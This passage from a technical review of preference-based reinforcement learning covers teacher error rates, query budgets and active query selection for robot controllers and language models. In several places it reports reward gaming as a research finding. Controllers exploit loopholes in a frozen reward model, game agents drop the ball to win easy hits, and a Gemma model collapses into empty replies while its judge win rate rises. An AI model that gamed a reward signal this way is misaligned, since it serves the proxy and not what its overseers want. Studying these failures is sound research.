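SARA assumes that the preferred clips share a pattern and that most of the labels follow it. If a teacher prefers an unusual clip for a good reason, the method treats that label much like a mistake, because the clip doesn't resemble the other preferred clips. With few answers, the preferred clips may not include another of that kind.

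Splitting the pairs also loses information. A poor clip that beats a terrible one joins the preferred group, while a good clip that loses to an excellent one joins the rejected group. Active selection could make this worse by choosing pairs that are close in quality. Rajaram and colleagues used fixed sets of answers, so they didn't test this effect.

### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a teacher

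When several people answer queries, the learner can judge each person by all of their answers together. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each teacher k a trust value, α, and learn it together with the reward:

P(teacher k prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ · (R(A) − R(B))))

If α is positive, the learner takes the teacher's answers at face value. If it is close to zero, the answers hardly affect the reward. If it is negative, the learner reverses them, so a teacher who consistently prefers the worse clip provides good information.

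A learner can get much more information from each answer if it knows which teacher gave it. Suppose three teachers never err and a fourth always does. A learner that treats all the answers alike faces a 25% error rate, so each answer carries at most 0.19 bits. If it knows which teacher is which, it can reverse the fourth teacher's answers and get a full bit from every answer.

However, the formula can't establish which teachers are right, because reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues handle this by starting with a reward of zero and equal trust in everyone, so the first training step works like a majority vote. In simulations without a robot, their method found the right sign about 99% of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered those who preferred the worse clip. With three such teachers and one reliable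 one, it got the sign wrong in all 200 runs.

They then trained controllers with three reliable teachers and one who tended to prefer the worse clip. No two teachers judged the same pair. On the sweeping task, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as RIME. On Cheetah, it scored about 800, while RIME scored at most 570. RIME was at a disadvantage because it doesn't use the teachers' identities. The gap was smaller when the fourth teacher answered at random instead.

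With 500 answers on Walker, the score was 533 when two teachers were reliable, two guessed and one preferred the worse clip. It was 263 when the fifth teacher guessed too. By 3,000 answers, the difference had disappeared.

The method assumes that a teacher's tendency is the same for every question. It gives less weight to a teacher who answers backwards only some of the time, but it can't learn that a teacher judges speed well and balance badly. It also needs enough answers from each teacher. If five teachers share the queries equally, each answers 100 of 500 but only 20 of 100. A teacher who is right 70% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting half or fewer of 20 answers right, and would then look no better than someone guessing.

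Comparing teachers' answers doesn't reveal a mistake that all the teachers make, because their answers agree.

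## Query budgets in practice and the judgements a controller has needed

Experimenters usually fix a total number of queries for each task, see how good the controller is, and try a few other totals. They rarely calculate the budget, though in theory they could measure the teacher's error rate, estimate how many bits the learner needs, and divide that by the number of bits each answer carries.

### Choosing the total

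*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) gave its algorithm 400, 700 or 1,400 answers on walking and running tasks and between 2,500 and 50,000 on robot-arm tasks. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) started from 6,800 answers per game and cut that to a half, a quarter and a sixth. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) used one-twentieth of the largest PEBBLE budget for each task. None of these papers based its totals on a measured error rate.

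Finding the right settings by trial takes queries that the published counts leave out. For the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately on every task. For one algorithm on the robot-arm tasks, they chose the number of queries per session from five values and the time between sessions from four. Trying each of the 20 combinations once would use 20 query budgets. A human teacher would have to answer all of those queries, whereas a scripted teacher can answer them without human effort.

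Two studies raised the budget when the error rate was higher. Cheng and colleagues at least doubled it when testing RIME at error rates of 20% and above, and Xie and colleagues added batches. Both teams knew the error rate exactly because their own software generated the errors. Ibarz and colleagues found that their human teachers were wrong 5% to 10% of the time, but they learned this from answers they had already collected.

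A useful measurement of the teacher's error rate takes many answers, which is one reason for not measuring it first. If a designer asks 20 test questions with known answers and the teacher gets two wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 32%. By the channel limit, the learner would need between 1.1 and 10 times as many answers as with a perfect teacher. With 20 mistakes in 200 test questions, the range narrows to between 1.5 and 2.6 times, but 200 answers is more than the whole budget in some experiments. The test questions would also have to be as hard as the ones the learner will ask later.

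### Spreading queries over training

Most systems collect answers in sessions and train between them. Lee and colleagues split 2,000 queries into ten sessions of 200 for walking tasks, and 20,000 queries into 200 sessions of 100 for robot-arm tasks.

Christiano and colleagues front-loaded their questions. For simulated robots, they collected a quarter of the answers before training began, using comparisons of clips from an untrained controller. The rate of questions then fell gradually and had halved after two million time steps. They wanted a good reward model from the start but also needed answers about the new situations that a better controller would reach. Ibarz and colleagues followed a similar schedule and were asking questions at about an eleventh of the initial rate by the end of training.

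Lee and colleagues compared three schedules with the same total number of queries. The even schedule had the same number in every session, a front-loaded one doubled the size of the first session, and a back-loaded one halved it. Neither uneven schedule was much better than the even one on most tasks.

That test used a teacher who never made mistakes, so it doesn't show which schedule works best when the teacher does. Front-loading gives the learner more answers to outweigh an early mistake, but it also means asking more questions while the robot's behaviour is hardest to judge.

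People don't always keep to a schedule. Christiano and colleagues attribute irregular progress on one simulated robot to a contractor who departed from the usual timetable. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, a scripted teacher answered after every round of training, while human teachers answered about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds.

### Asking in batches

Asking questions in batches saves time, because the software doesn't have to retrain the reward model and search for a new query after every answer. The disadvantage is that the software chooses every question in a batch before seeing any of that batch's answers.

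The bisecting learner shows how many extra questions batching can require. If it asks b questions at once, at evenly spaced values, the answers narrow the range to 1/(b + 1) of its width. Shrinking the range to 1/1,024 of its width takes ten questions asked one at a time, 15 in batches of three (five rounds), 62 in batches of 31 (two rounds), and 1,023 in a single batch. The increase is this large because the learner finds out from each answer only which side of a value the target is on.

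The extra questions give some protection against mistakes. In a batch of 31, the correct answers are all "above" up to the target and all "below" after it, so a single wrong answer stands out unless it falls on one of the two nearest values on either side of the target. A learner that asks one question at a time has no way to detect the mistake.

Uncertainty-based selection can also put many similar questions in one batch, since similar pairs get similar scores. The coverage rule that Lee and colleagues tested is meant to prevent this, but on Quadruped the uncertainty rules worked better without it.

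*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) chooses batches of queries using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for finding the most informative set of measurements. Several teachers can then answer the queries at the same time. The paper proves guarantees for the method and reports that, after a small number of queries, it is competitive with learning from the true reward.

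Even without batches, a designer has to decide how much computing time to devote to finding better questions. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) compared two selection rules. Query by disagreement draws two controllers from those the learner considers plausible and asks about them if they behave differently enough. Expected belief change scores each pair in a set of candidates by how much the answer is expected to change the learner's beliefs. Expected belief change did slightly better on three of four tasks but took about ten times as long to compute.

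### Asking only when unsure

Query by disagreement normally asks about a pair only if it passes a threshold. Wilson and colleagues set the threshold so that if one of the two controllers were the one the teacher wanted, the teacher would pick it roughly 95% of the time. This avoids pairs that look alike. If no pair passes after a certain number of attempts, the learner asks about the best one it has found, so the threshold never ends the questioning.

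Some learners have rules for when to stop asking questions. A learner that uses information gain can stop when no question is worth the teacher's time, and the learners studied by Sekhari and colleagues and by Zhao and Jun ask only about what is still in doubt. The main experiments with neural networks have nevertheless used a fixed number of queries.

A stopping rule based on the learner's uncertainty is only as reliable as the learner's model of the teacher. If the first answer is wrong, a bisecting learner with hard cuts becomes more and more certain of a value far from the truth, and the rule would stop it there.

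Stopping the queries can also cause trouble when the teacher's answers were good. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new controllers. In three of the nine games, the new controllers did much worse than those trained while answers were still coming in. They had exploited loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose while the game score fell. In the original runs, the teacher's new answers could penalise such behaviour as it appeared. A designer may therefore need to keep some queries for the end of training, even if the reward model already predicts the teacher's answers well.

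### Early counts with small controllers

Wilson and colleagues tested their method on four standard control problems, with controllers that had between 12 and 100 parameters. Their scripted teacher used a good controller as its reference and preferred whichever short run came closer to what that controller would have done. It made random mistakes, mostly when the two runs were almost equally close.

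On one task, a two-link robot had to swing itself up into a handstand. The learner needed only 25 queries, even when it chose them at random. On mountain car, 50 queries chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones. But the learner knew which features of the state mattered and had a simulator that could start a run from any state.

Experiments by Akrour and colleagues between 2012 and 2014 had answer counts of the same order of magnitude, including about 15 for APRIL on mountain car. Their tasks were also small, and the researchers supplied much of the knowledge the learner needed.

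### Neural networks and human teachers

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the method to neural networks and tested it with both scripted and human teachers. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 answers were enough to nearly match a controller trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. A four-legged robot did better with human answers than with scripted ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

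Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human answers per game on seven Atari games. The results varied more, and the controller never got past the first level of Q\*bert. Training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer scripted ones. An answer carries 60% of a bit under the channel limit when the error rate is about 8%, which is within the range Ibarz and colleagues later measured for their own contractors. The match could be a coincidence, because Christiano and colleagues also suspected that their contractors disagreed with each other and answered at uneven rates. Each result with human teachers comes from a single run.

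The researchers then used their own answers to teach three behaviours for which no reward formula existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, given in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and a car in a racing game learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300.

A year later, Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations by an expert player on nine Atari games. At their rate of 750 answers an hour, the full 6,800 answers take about nine hours. The demonstrations for each game took 12 to 84 minutes to record and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. With about 1,000 scripted answers, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

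They also replaced the scripted teacher with contractors, using either 3,400 or 6,800 answers. The contractors' answers worked better than scripted ones in one game, about as well in most, and clearly worse in three: Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. To test whether mistakes caused the worse results, the researchers added random errors to the scripted answers. Errors at the contractors' rates did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

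Contractors' answers sometimes departed from the game score because the contractors valued different things, not because they slipped. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the controller sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the controller became passive. More answers of the same kind wouldn't have fixed either behaviour.

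### Getting by with fewer answers

On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400 answers from a teacher who never erred to match a controller trained on the true reward. It did the same on six robot-arm tasks with up to 50,000 answers. Lee, Smith and Abbeel then did the teaching themselves, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught a simulated cart to swing a pole with 50 answers, a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50, and a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward formula had earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. When trained on 200 human answers instead, it learned to walk on both.

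Hejna and Sadigh reduced the number of questions needed by first training the reward model on other tasks. They used ten robot-arm tasks with known rewards to search for starting weights from which a few training steps would fit the answers for a new task. Whenever new answers arrived, they reset the model to these weights and retrained it on all the answers so far. A version that continued training without resetting did worse. Resetting also means that an early mistake distorts the fit no more than a late one, although it can still affect which questions come next.

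On almost all of six new tasks, Hejna and Sadigh's method succeeded nearly every time with a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budget. Using half as many answers made little difference on three of the six. But the ten earlier tasks needed comparisons too, and these took no human effort only because somebody had already written the rewards. Hejna and Sadigh expect their method to do worse than starting from scratch if the new task is very different from the old ones.

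When the researchers turned to human teachers, they found that people often could not tell apart the two behaviours in the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most. They point out that a learner with only a handful of answers is more sensitive to errors in them. They therefore let people skip difficult pairs, chose more of the queries at random, and trained the controller for longer between sessions. With these changes, people taught a simulated arm to close a window, which PEBBLE could not learn from human answers.

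Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used the robot's own experience to reduce the number of answers needed from a teacher. Part of their reward model also learns from that experience to predict what will happen after each action, so the teacher's answers only have to show which outcomes are good. With 50 error-free answers, a four-legged robot reached 83% of the performance it achieved with the true reward, compared with 38% for plain PEBBLE. On robot-arm tasks, the method needed thousands of answers and helped much less. With 2,500 answers, performance on button press rose from 37% to 49%, and a variant of the method failed completely.

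These averages are uncertain, even with ten runs each. For example, when Metcalf and colleagues combined their method with the updated version of Christiano's algorithm, the four-legged robot did better with 50 answers than with 100.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 still mostly use between 100 and a few thousand answers. Mu and colleagues used 100 for their walking robot, and Merk and colleagues used about 1,000 for their drone. Much of the recent progress has been in handling mistaken answers, for example through batch cutting.

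### What choosing the queries contributed

Only some of the savings came from active selection. Wilson and colleagues found that it had a large effect on mountain car and cart-pole but little on their other two tasks. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing queries by ensemble disagreement led to worse performance than choosing them at random on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues dropped this method because it was no better than random selection and slowed training.

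Later results are somewhat more favourable. In *PEBBLE*, uncertainty rules helped on Quadruped and on the harder arm tasks, but not on the simpler ones. Hejna and Sadigh found a clear benefit on a drawer-opening task and none on some other tasks.

The early and later results may differ partly because "random" means different things in them. Wilson and colleagues' random selection compared two controllers drawn from the learner's initial beliefs, ignoring the teacher's answers. Many of the pairs were hard to tell apart, and later ones resembled earlier ones. In deep reinforcement learning, random selection draws clips from a controller that has already learned from the teacher's answers. As the controller improves, the teacher sees new behaviour even if the software doesn't select pairs for how informative they are.

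### The counts compared

The table lists the studies from fewest judgements to most. "Close calls" means the scripted teacher erred only, or almost only, when the two behaviours were similar in quality.

| Study | Task | Selection rule | Teacher | Error rate | Judgements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2013 | Wheeled robot approaching another | Expected utility | Researchers | Unknown, at least one mistake | 5 | Reached the goal in all five runs |
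| APRIL, 2012 | Mountain car | Approximate expected utility | Scripted | 0% | About 15 | Matched learning from a demonstration |
| *Programming by Feedback*, 2014 | Balancing a bicycle | Expected utility | Scripted | Close calls | 15 | Stayed balanced |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Mountain car | Expected belief change | Scripted | Close calls | 50 | Matched over 500 random queries |
| Metcalf and colleagues, 2022 | Four-legged walking | Ensemble disagreement | Scripted | 0% | 50 | 83% of performance with true reward |
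| *PEBBLE*, 2021 | Backflip | Most even odds | Researchers | Unknown | 50 | Did a backflip |
| Mu and colleagues, 2025 | Walking | Disagreement, distinguishable pairs favoured | Researchers | 13% | 100 | Score of 421 |
| RIME, 2024 | Backflip | Ensemble disagreement | Students | Nearly 40%, against a formula | 100 | Did consecutive backflips |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Eight simulated robot tasks | Ensemble disagreement | Mostly contractors | Unknown | 700 | Close to true reward on most |
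| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Backflip | Ensemble disagreement | Researchers | Unknown | 900 | Did repeated backflips |
| Xie and colleagues, 2025 | Walking | Disagreement among sampled reward models | Scripted | 20% | 1,200 | Nearly matched 800 perfect answers |
| *PEBBLE*, 2021 | Walking and running | Most even odds | Scripted | 0% | 1,400 | Matched true reward |
| Hejna and Sadigh, 2022 | Six robot-arm tasks | Ensemble disagreement | Scripted | 0% | Up to 2,500 | Nearly 100% success on almost all |
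| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Seven Atari games | Ensemble disagreement | Contractors | Unknown | 5,500 | Varied by game |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Nine Atari games, with demonstrations | Random | Contractors | 5–10% | 3,400 or 6,800 | Similar to scripted answers in most games |
| RIME, 2024 | Pressing a button | Ensemble disagreement | Scripted | 10% | 10,000 | 99.9% success |
| *PEBBLE*, 2021 | Six robot-arm tasks | Most even odds | Scripted | 0% | 2,500 to 50,000 | Matched true reward |

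### Why the counts differ so much

The size of the reward model explains part of the range. The wheeled robot had to learn 16 weights, while PEBBLE's reward model has more than 130,000. But PEBBLE used the same reward model design for walking, where 1,400 answers were enough, and for the arm tasks, which took up to 50,000.

Part of that difference comes from the length of the clips. PEBBLE's walking clips lasted 50 time steps and its arm clips only ten. With two clips per pair, the teacher sees 140,000 steps of behaviour in 1,400 walking pairs and 200,000 in 10,000 arm pairs. The arm budget is therefore about seven times as large as the walking budget when measured in pairs, but only about 1.4 times as large when measured in steps.

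Clip length also affects how much work an answer takes. Akrour and colleagues asked about whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips and collected about 100 times as many comparisons, in what they estimate was less than ten times as much human time. They found that longer clips gave the learner more information per answer but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers used the shortest clips that avoided this.

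Some tasks also have to be learned in stages. Hejna and Sadigh point out that a teacher can't say where a robot should put a block until the robot has learned to grasp it. Answers collected before then reveal little about where the block should go, however well the software chooses the questions.

Prior knowledge from hand-designed states, a simulator, demonstrations, or training on related tasks can replace many judgements. The count of judgements excludes this knowledge, although somebody had to provide it.

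The studies also use different standards of success. Three of them taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, with 50, 100 and 900 answers, but Christiano and colleagues wanted the robot to land upright and flip again, which is harder than a single flip. The counts therefore don't show that PEBBLE was 18 times as efficient as their method.

We can learn little about ordinary teachers from the lowest counts. Of the six entries with 50 judgements or fewer, four used scripted teachers that never erred or erred mainly on close calls. In the other two, the researchers who built the system also taught it. None of the six tested a teacher who makes random mistakes on obvious comparisons, which do the most damage when there are few answers.

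## Whether choosing questions still pays when training language models

A language model is also a controller, one that observes a prompt and writes a response. In each query, the teacher compares two responses to the same prompt. Unlike an untrained robot, the model starts out competent, because it has already learned from a vast amount of text and usually from examples of good responses. The comparisons only have to adjust its behavior, but the experiments described here still use between 128 and 300,000 of them.

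No single person answers that many queries, so developers hire many annotators or use another model as the judge. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) tested two possible judges by asking each about the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 repeated its choice more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60%. If the errors were independent, those figures would imply error rates of about 5% and 28%, but the test can't detect errors that a judge repeats.

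Annotators also disagree with each other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates mistakes, such as preferring a fluent but wrong response, from ambiguity, such as when one user wants detail that another finds wordy. Estimates of noise usually combine the two. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite reports of more than 25% noise in HH-RLHF, a popular set of human judgements. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, put the usual range at 20% to 40%.

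### Entropy, margin and experimental design

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model to fit the preferences directly. DPO still implies a reward for each response y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) = c · log [ p_now(y | x) / p_start(y | x) ]

Here p_now is the probability that the current model writes y, p_start is the probability before preference training, and c sets the scale. Training fits these rewards to the teacher's answers with the Bradley-Terry formula.

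Muldrew and colleagues compared random selection with three selection rules for DPO training. The entropy rule picks the prompts for which the model's output is most uncertain, estimated from eight sample responses. The margin rule picks the response pairs with the largest difference in reward, |r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)|. A hybrid rule filters prompts by entropy, then filters their response pairs by margin.

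The margin rule picks pairs for which the model confidently predicts the winner. This seems counterintuitive, but DPO changes the model most when the teacher contradicts a confident prediction, and the rule found many pairs where the model's confident prediction was wrong.

The researchers tested the rules on two models with about 800 million parameters, using GPT-4 both as the teacher and to score the results. One model completed film reviews and the other summarised forum posts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's reviews to the original model's, and the trained model's summaries to human ones, averaged over nine runs.

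| Task | Labels | Random | Margin | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

On film reviews, the hybrid rule did about as well as random selection with a third fewer labels (512 instead of 768). The rules made no clear difference with the first 128 labels. This makes sense for the margin rule, because p_now equals p_start before training, so every implied reward is zero.

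Other researchers borrowed criteria from experimental design. D-optimal design shrinks the overall uncertainty about the reward weights, and G-optimal design shrinks the largest uncertainty about any one pair. Zhao and Jun object that both ignore the sign of the estimated difference in reward. Suppose the learner estimates this difference as 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. G-optimal design reduces the uncertainty about the first pair, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun divide the uncertainty by the size of the estimated difference, which gives 0.67 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second, so their learner focuses on the second. They report better results than existing methods on real preference data, but their criterion leads the learner to ask the teacher about near-ties, where people err most.

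A learner can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that give each annotator a separate rationality constant and then choose the pair and the annotator together.

### Random selection with modern models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the hybrid rule on newer models and found little or no benefit. The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models learned to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each goal.

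In every round, the current model generated several responses to each prompt, the software selected pairs at random or by the hybrid rule, and a judge labelled them. Both methods had the same labelling budget and number of training steps. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model, through the stronger Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver, to three versions of GPT-5.

The main measure was the win rate, meaning how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to that of the same model before preference training. Counting the published averages over three runs gives this picture:

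| Judge | Settings | Random selection ahead | Active selection ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 versions | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. With the GPT-5 judges, though, random selection beat active selection by 3 to 19 percentage points every time, so "no benefit" understates how poorly active selection did there.

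Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection, with each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model taking 181 seconds instead of 9. Three minutes of computing may be worthwhile if it saves some of an expert's time, but in these tests it mostly didn't.

Active selection made some unstable training runs steadier. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by an average of 10 points with the Beaver judge and 12 with DeBERTa. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The runs behind these averages varied widely, and some collapsed while others were fine. Oh and colleagues suggest that the selection rule may reduce variance in models prone to collapse.

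Their other results make even this benefit doubtful. On general instructions with the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9 points on average with active selection and gained 1 with random selection. With the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B lost 9 or 10 points with both selection methods. Each setting had three runs, so one collapsed run can determine the average.

A model could also collapse despite a high win rate. In one example, Gemma-2B trained with the Beaver judge ended up giving an empty response to all 16 sampled prompts, while its win rate rose above 70%. A rule that taught the model the judge's preferences faster could therefore raise its score but make the model worse.

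Oh and colleagues think random selection does well because a capable model's responses are already varied and relevant. Similarly, a robot controller produces varied behavior as it improves.

The study covers one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, and it doesn't inject label errors. The judges differ in quality, but each one partly defines success in its own setting, so comparing them doesn't show how much harm their mistakes do.

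### Rules that look for large gaps

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found large gains from a different kind of rule. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, an ensemble of reward models estimated their quality, and a selection rule picked two for a judge model to compare. The researchers used the resulting labels to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model by DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, in points out of 100.

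| Rule | Pairs it looks for | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | One that may be the best, one that may be the worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | A large model's response and a small model's | 13.7 | 10.0 |

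InfoMax and double Thompson sampling, which come from earlier theory, did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which Melikidze and colleagues designed, used 5,000 to 10,000 labels and beat random selection with 60,000. The reduction in labels was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match training on the full original dataset.

DeltaQwen doesn't use a judge. It treats the larger model's response as the better one, and it still came first for fine-tuning, mostly because of one benchmark. This suggests that much of the gain from pairs with wide quality gaps comes from the responses themselves rather than the judge's choice between them. DPO trains the language model on the text of both responses, so pairing a good response with a bad one is useful even when the winner is predictable. A reward model learns more from the judge's choice, which may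 be why DeltaQwen did so badly at reward modeling.

The source of the responses may also explain why Melikidze and colleagues found gains where Oh and colleagues didn't. Thirty models of very different sizes produce responses that differ widely in quality, giving the method wider gaps to choose from, but several responses from one model are likely to be more alike.

Pairs with wide gaps should also reduce teacher error, since people seldom get an obvious comparison wrong. Melikidze and colleagues argue that these pairs give a less noisy signal. They didn't test this by adding errors, and their judge was a model, so the effect on human error rates is unknown.

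### Ten times fewer labels

The largest reported reduction in labels comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which a model with 9 billion parameters trained on fewer than 20,000 labels matched ordinary training on 200,000. The labels came from a much larger reward model, itself trained on human judgements. It chose between responses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it often erred when two responses scored nearly the same.

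The selection rule is a larger version of ensemble disagreement. The model generates 16 responses to a prompt, 100 small networks predict the winner of every possible pair, and the software selects the pair on which their predictions vary most as the query.

Only part of the tenfold saving comes from this rule. The new method also updated the language model after every batch of 64 answers, whereas ordinary training took all its responses from the starting model. Asghari and colleagues also ran a version that updated just as often but picked two of the 16 responses at random. It did much better than ordinary training, and using the rule to choose the pairs improved the results further. They describe both gains as enormous but give the tenfold figure only for the two combined. Their forecast of a thousandfold saving with a million labels is an extrapolation.

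This is still good evidence that active selection can beat random selection when both learn from the current model's responses. Oh and colleagues found no benefit in that situation. Asghari and colleagues had 20 times as many prompts and kept a separate reward model with an explicit measure of its uncertainty, whereas the hybrid rule relies on the rewards that DPO implies. Any of these differences could have contributed to the different results.

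In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) retested Muldrew's rules on mathematics, where the teacher can check the final answer. On school word problems, one model reached 39.4% accuracy after four rounds with the hybrid rule and 34.6% with random selection. On competition problems, the hybrid rule did not help the same model in the first round, when accuracy was 11.3% with the rule and 11.4% with random selection.

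CoAct asks the teacher only about doubtful cases and lets the model label the rest. The model solves each problem several times and treats its most frequent answer as the better one. By the last round, CoAct's accuracy was 4 to 8 points above that of the best rival method, but it also trained on many more labels, so the gain can't all be due to better questions.

Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on what error-prone labels are worth. Suppose a learner has N clean labels from the teacher and adds M labels with an error rate of ε. Its shortfall from the best possible controller then shrinks by a factor of at least

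√( 1 + M(1 − 2ε)² / N )

A label with a 20% error rate therefore counts as 0.36 of a clean one, and a label with a 40% error rate as 0.04. With 1,000 clean labels and 4,000 at a 20% error rate, the factor is 1.56. The bound assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. A model that labels its own work may repeat a mistake across many similar problems, so Xu and colleagues send some of its confident labels to the teacher.

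### Noise in large datasets

With thousands of labels, the leverage of any one answer is tiny, so a single slip hardly matters. A high error rate still does. Im and Li prove that when the errors are random flips, a model can keep its own mistakes close to zero as long as the error rate stays below roughly

½ − C · ((2 + γ) / γ) · √( log N / N )

N is the number of labels, C is a constant, and γ measures how tightly examples of the same kind cluster together. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 makes the term after the minus sign about seven times smaller, so the model can tolerate an error rate much closer to 50%. Loosening the clusters by reducing γ from 1 to 0.1 makes the term seven times larger, so a learner with 100 labels would need nearly 10,000 to tolerate the same error rate as before. The theorem covers a simple case in which each response is a single token (a word or part of one). Tests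 on a model with 8 billion parameters also showed that the damage from noise depended on how the examples were distributed.

Wang and colleagues change the loss function instead of adding labels. Let Δ be how much higher the model scores the response that the teacher preferred. A standard loss pulls hardest on the model when Δ is very negative, but many of those labels are mistakes. Their corrected loss is

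loss = −log [ (exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1) ],  with a = η / (1 − η)

where η is the assumed error rate. With η = 20%, a label that contradicts the model by 5 pulls with a strength of 0.02, compared with 0.99 under the standard loss. The pull is strongest, at 0.33, when the model is only slightly on the other side. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss still has the right optimum if the true error rate is lower than η, so a designer can safely guess high.

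This protection conflicts with the margin rule. Muldrew and colleagues look for pairs on which the model is confidently wrong, because the model learns most from them under the standard loss. The software can't distinguish these from mislabelled pairs on which the model is confidently right. The corrected loss would ignore both kinds, including much of what the margin rule is meant to find.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how performance grows as the number of comparisons rises from 600 to 300,000. A reward model with 70 billion parameters acted as the teacher, and smaller reward models learned from its answers. With perfect answers, the best achievable reward rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The researchers then drew the answers from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the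 300,000 labels.

The same trend held, but the formula fit the data less closely. For the smallest reward model, it explained 95% of the variation, down from 99%. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend becomes clear, but they don't estimate how many more.

A third of the labels were wrong, but Bradley-Terry errors fall mostly on near-ties, where they do the least harm. If the errors had fallen evenly on all pairs, the channel limit would require about 13 times as many answers. We can therefore infer little about careless annotators from this result. The pairs were also chosen without regard to the answers, and Aouad and colleagues leave active selection to future work.

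### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary both the selection rule and the teacher's error rate while training a language model on preferences. Keswani and colleagues varied both in a study of moral choices, but they used simulated people and simple models.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a study of control tasks, gives limited evidence of how real disagreement might affect active selection. It compares active and random versions of several learners. With error-free scripted answers, the paper's own active method matched or beat the other algorithms on most tasks. With labels from a crowd of real people, no active version beat its random counterpart. But none of the learners fitted the crowd's labels well, so the labels may have been too inconsistent for any selection rule to help.

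Outside preference learning, *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) studies active learning when the annotator has a set error rate and also labelled the starting data. *SoQal* (2020) varies both the error rate and the rule for deciding when to consult an expert about heart recordings. In one of its tests, raising the rate of random errors from 5% to 80% cut a standard accuracy score from 0.68 to 0.56, where guessing scores 0.5. But a heart recording has a correct diagnosis, so any other label is an error, whereas two annotators who disagree about a chatbot's response may both be reporting their preferences accurately.
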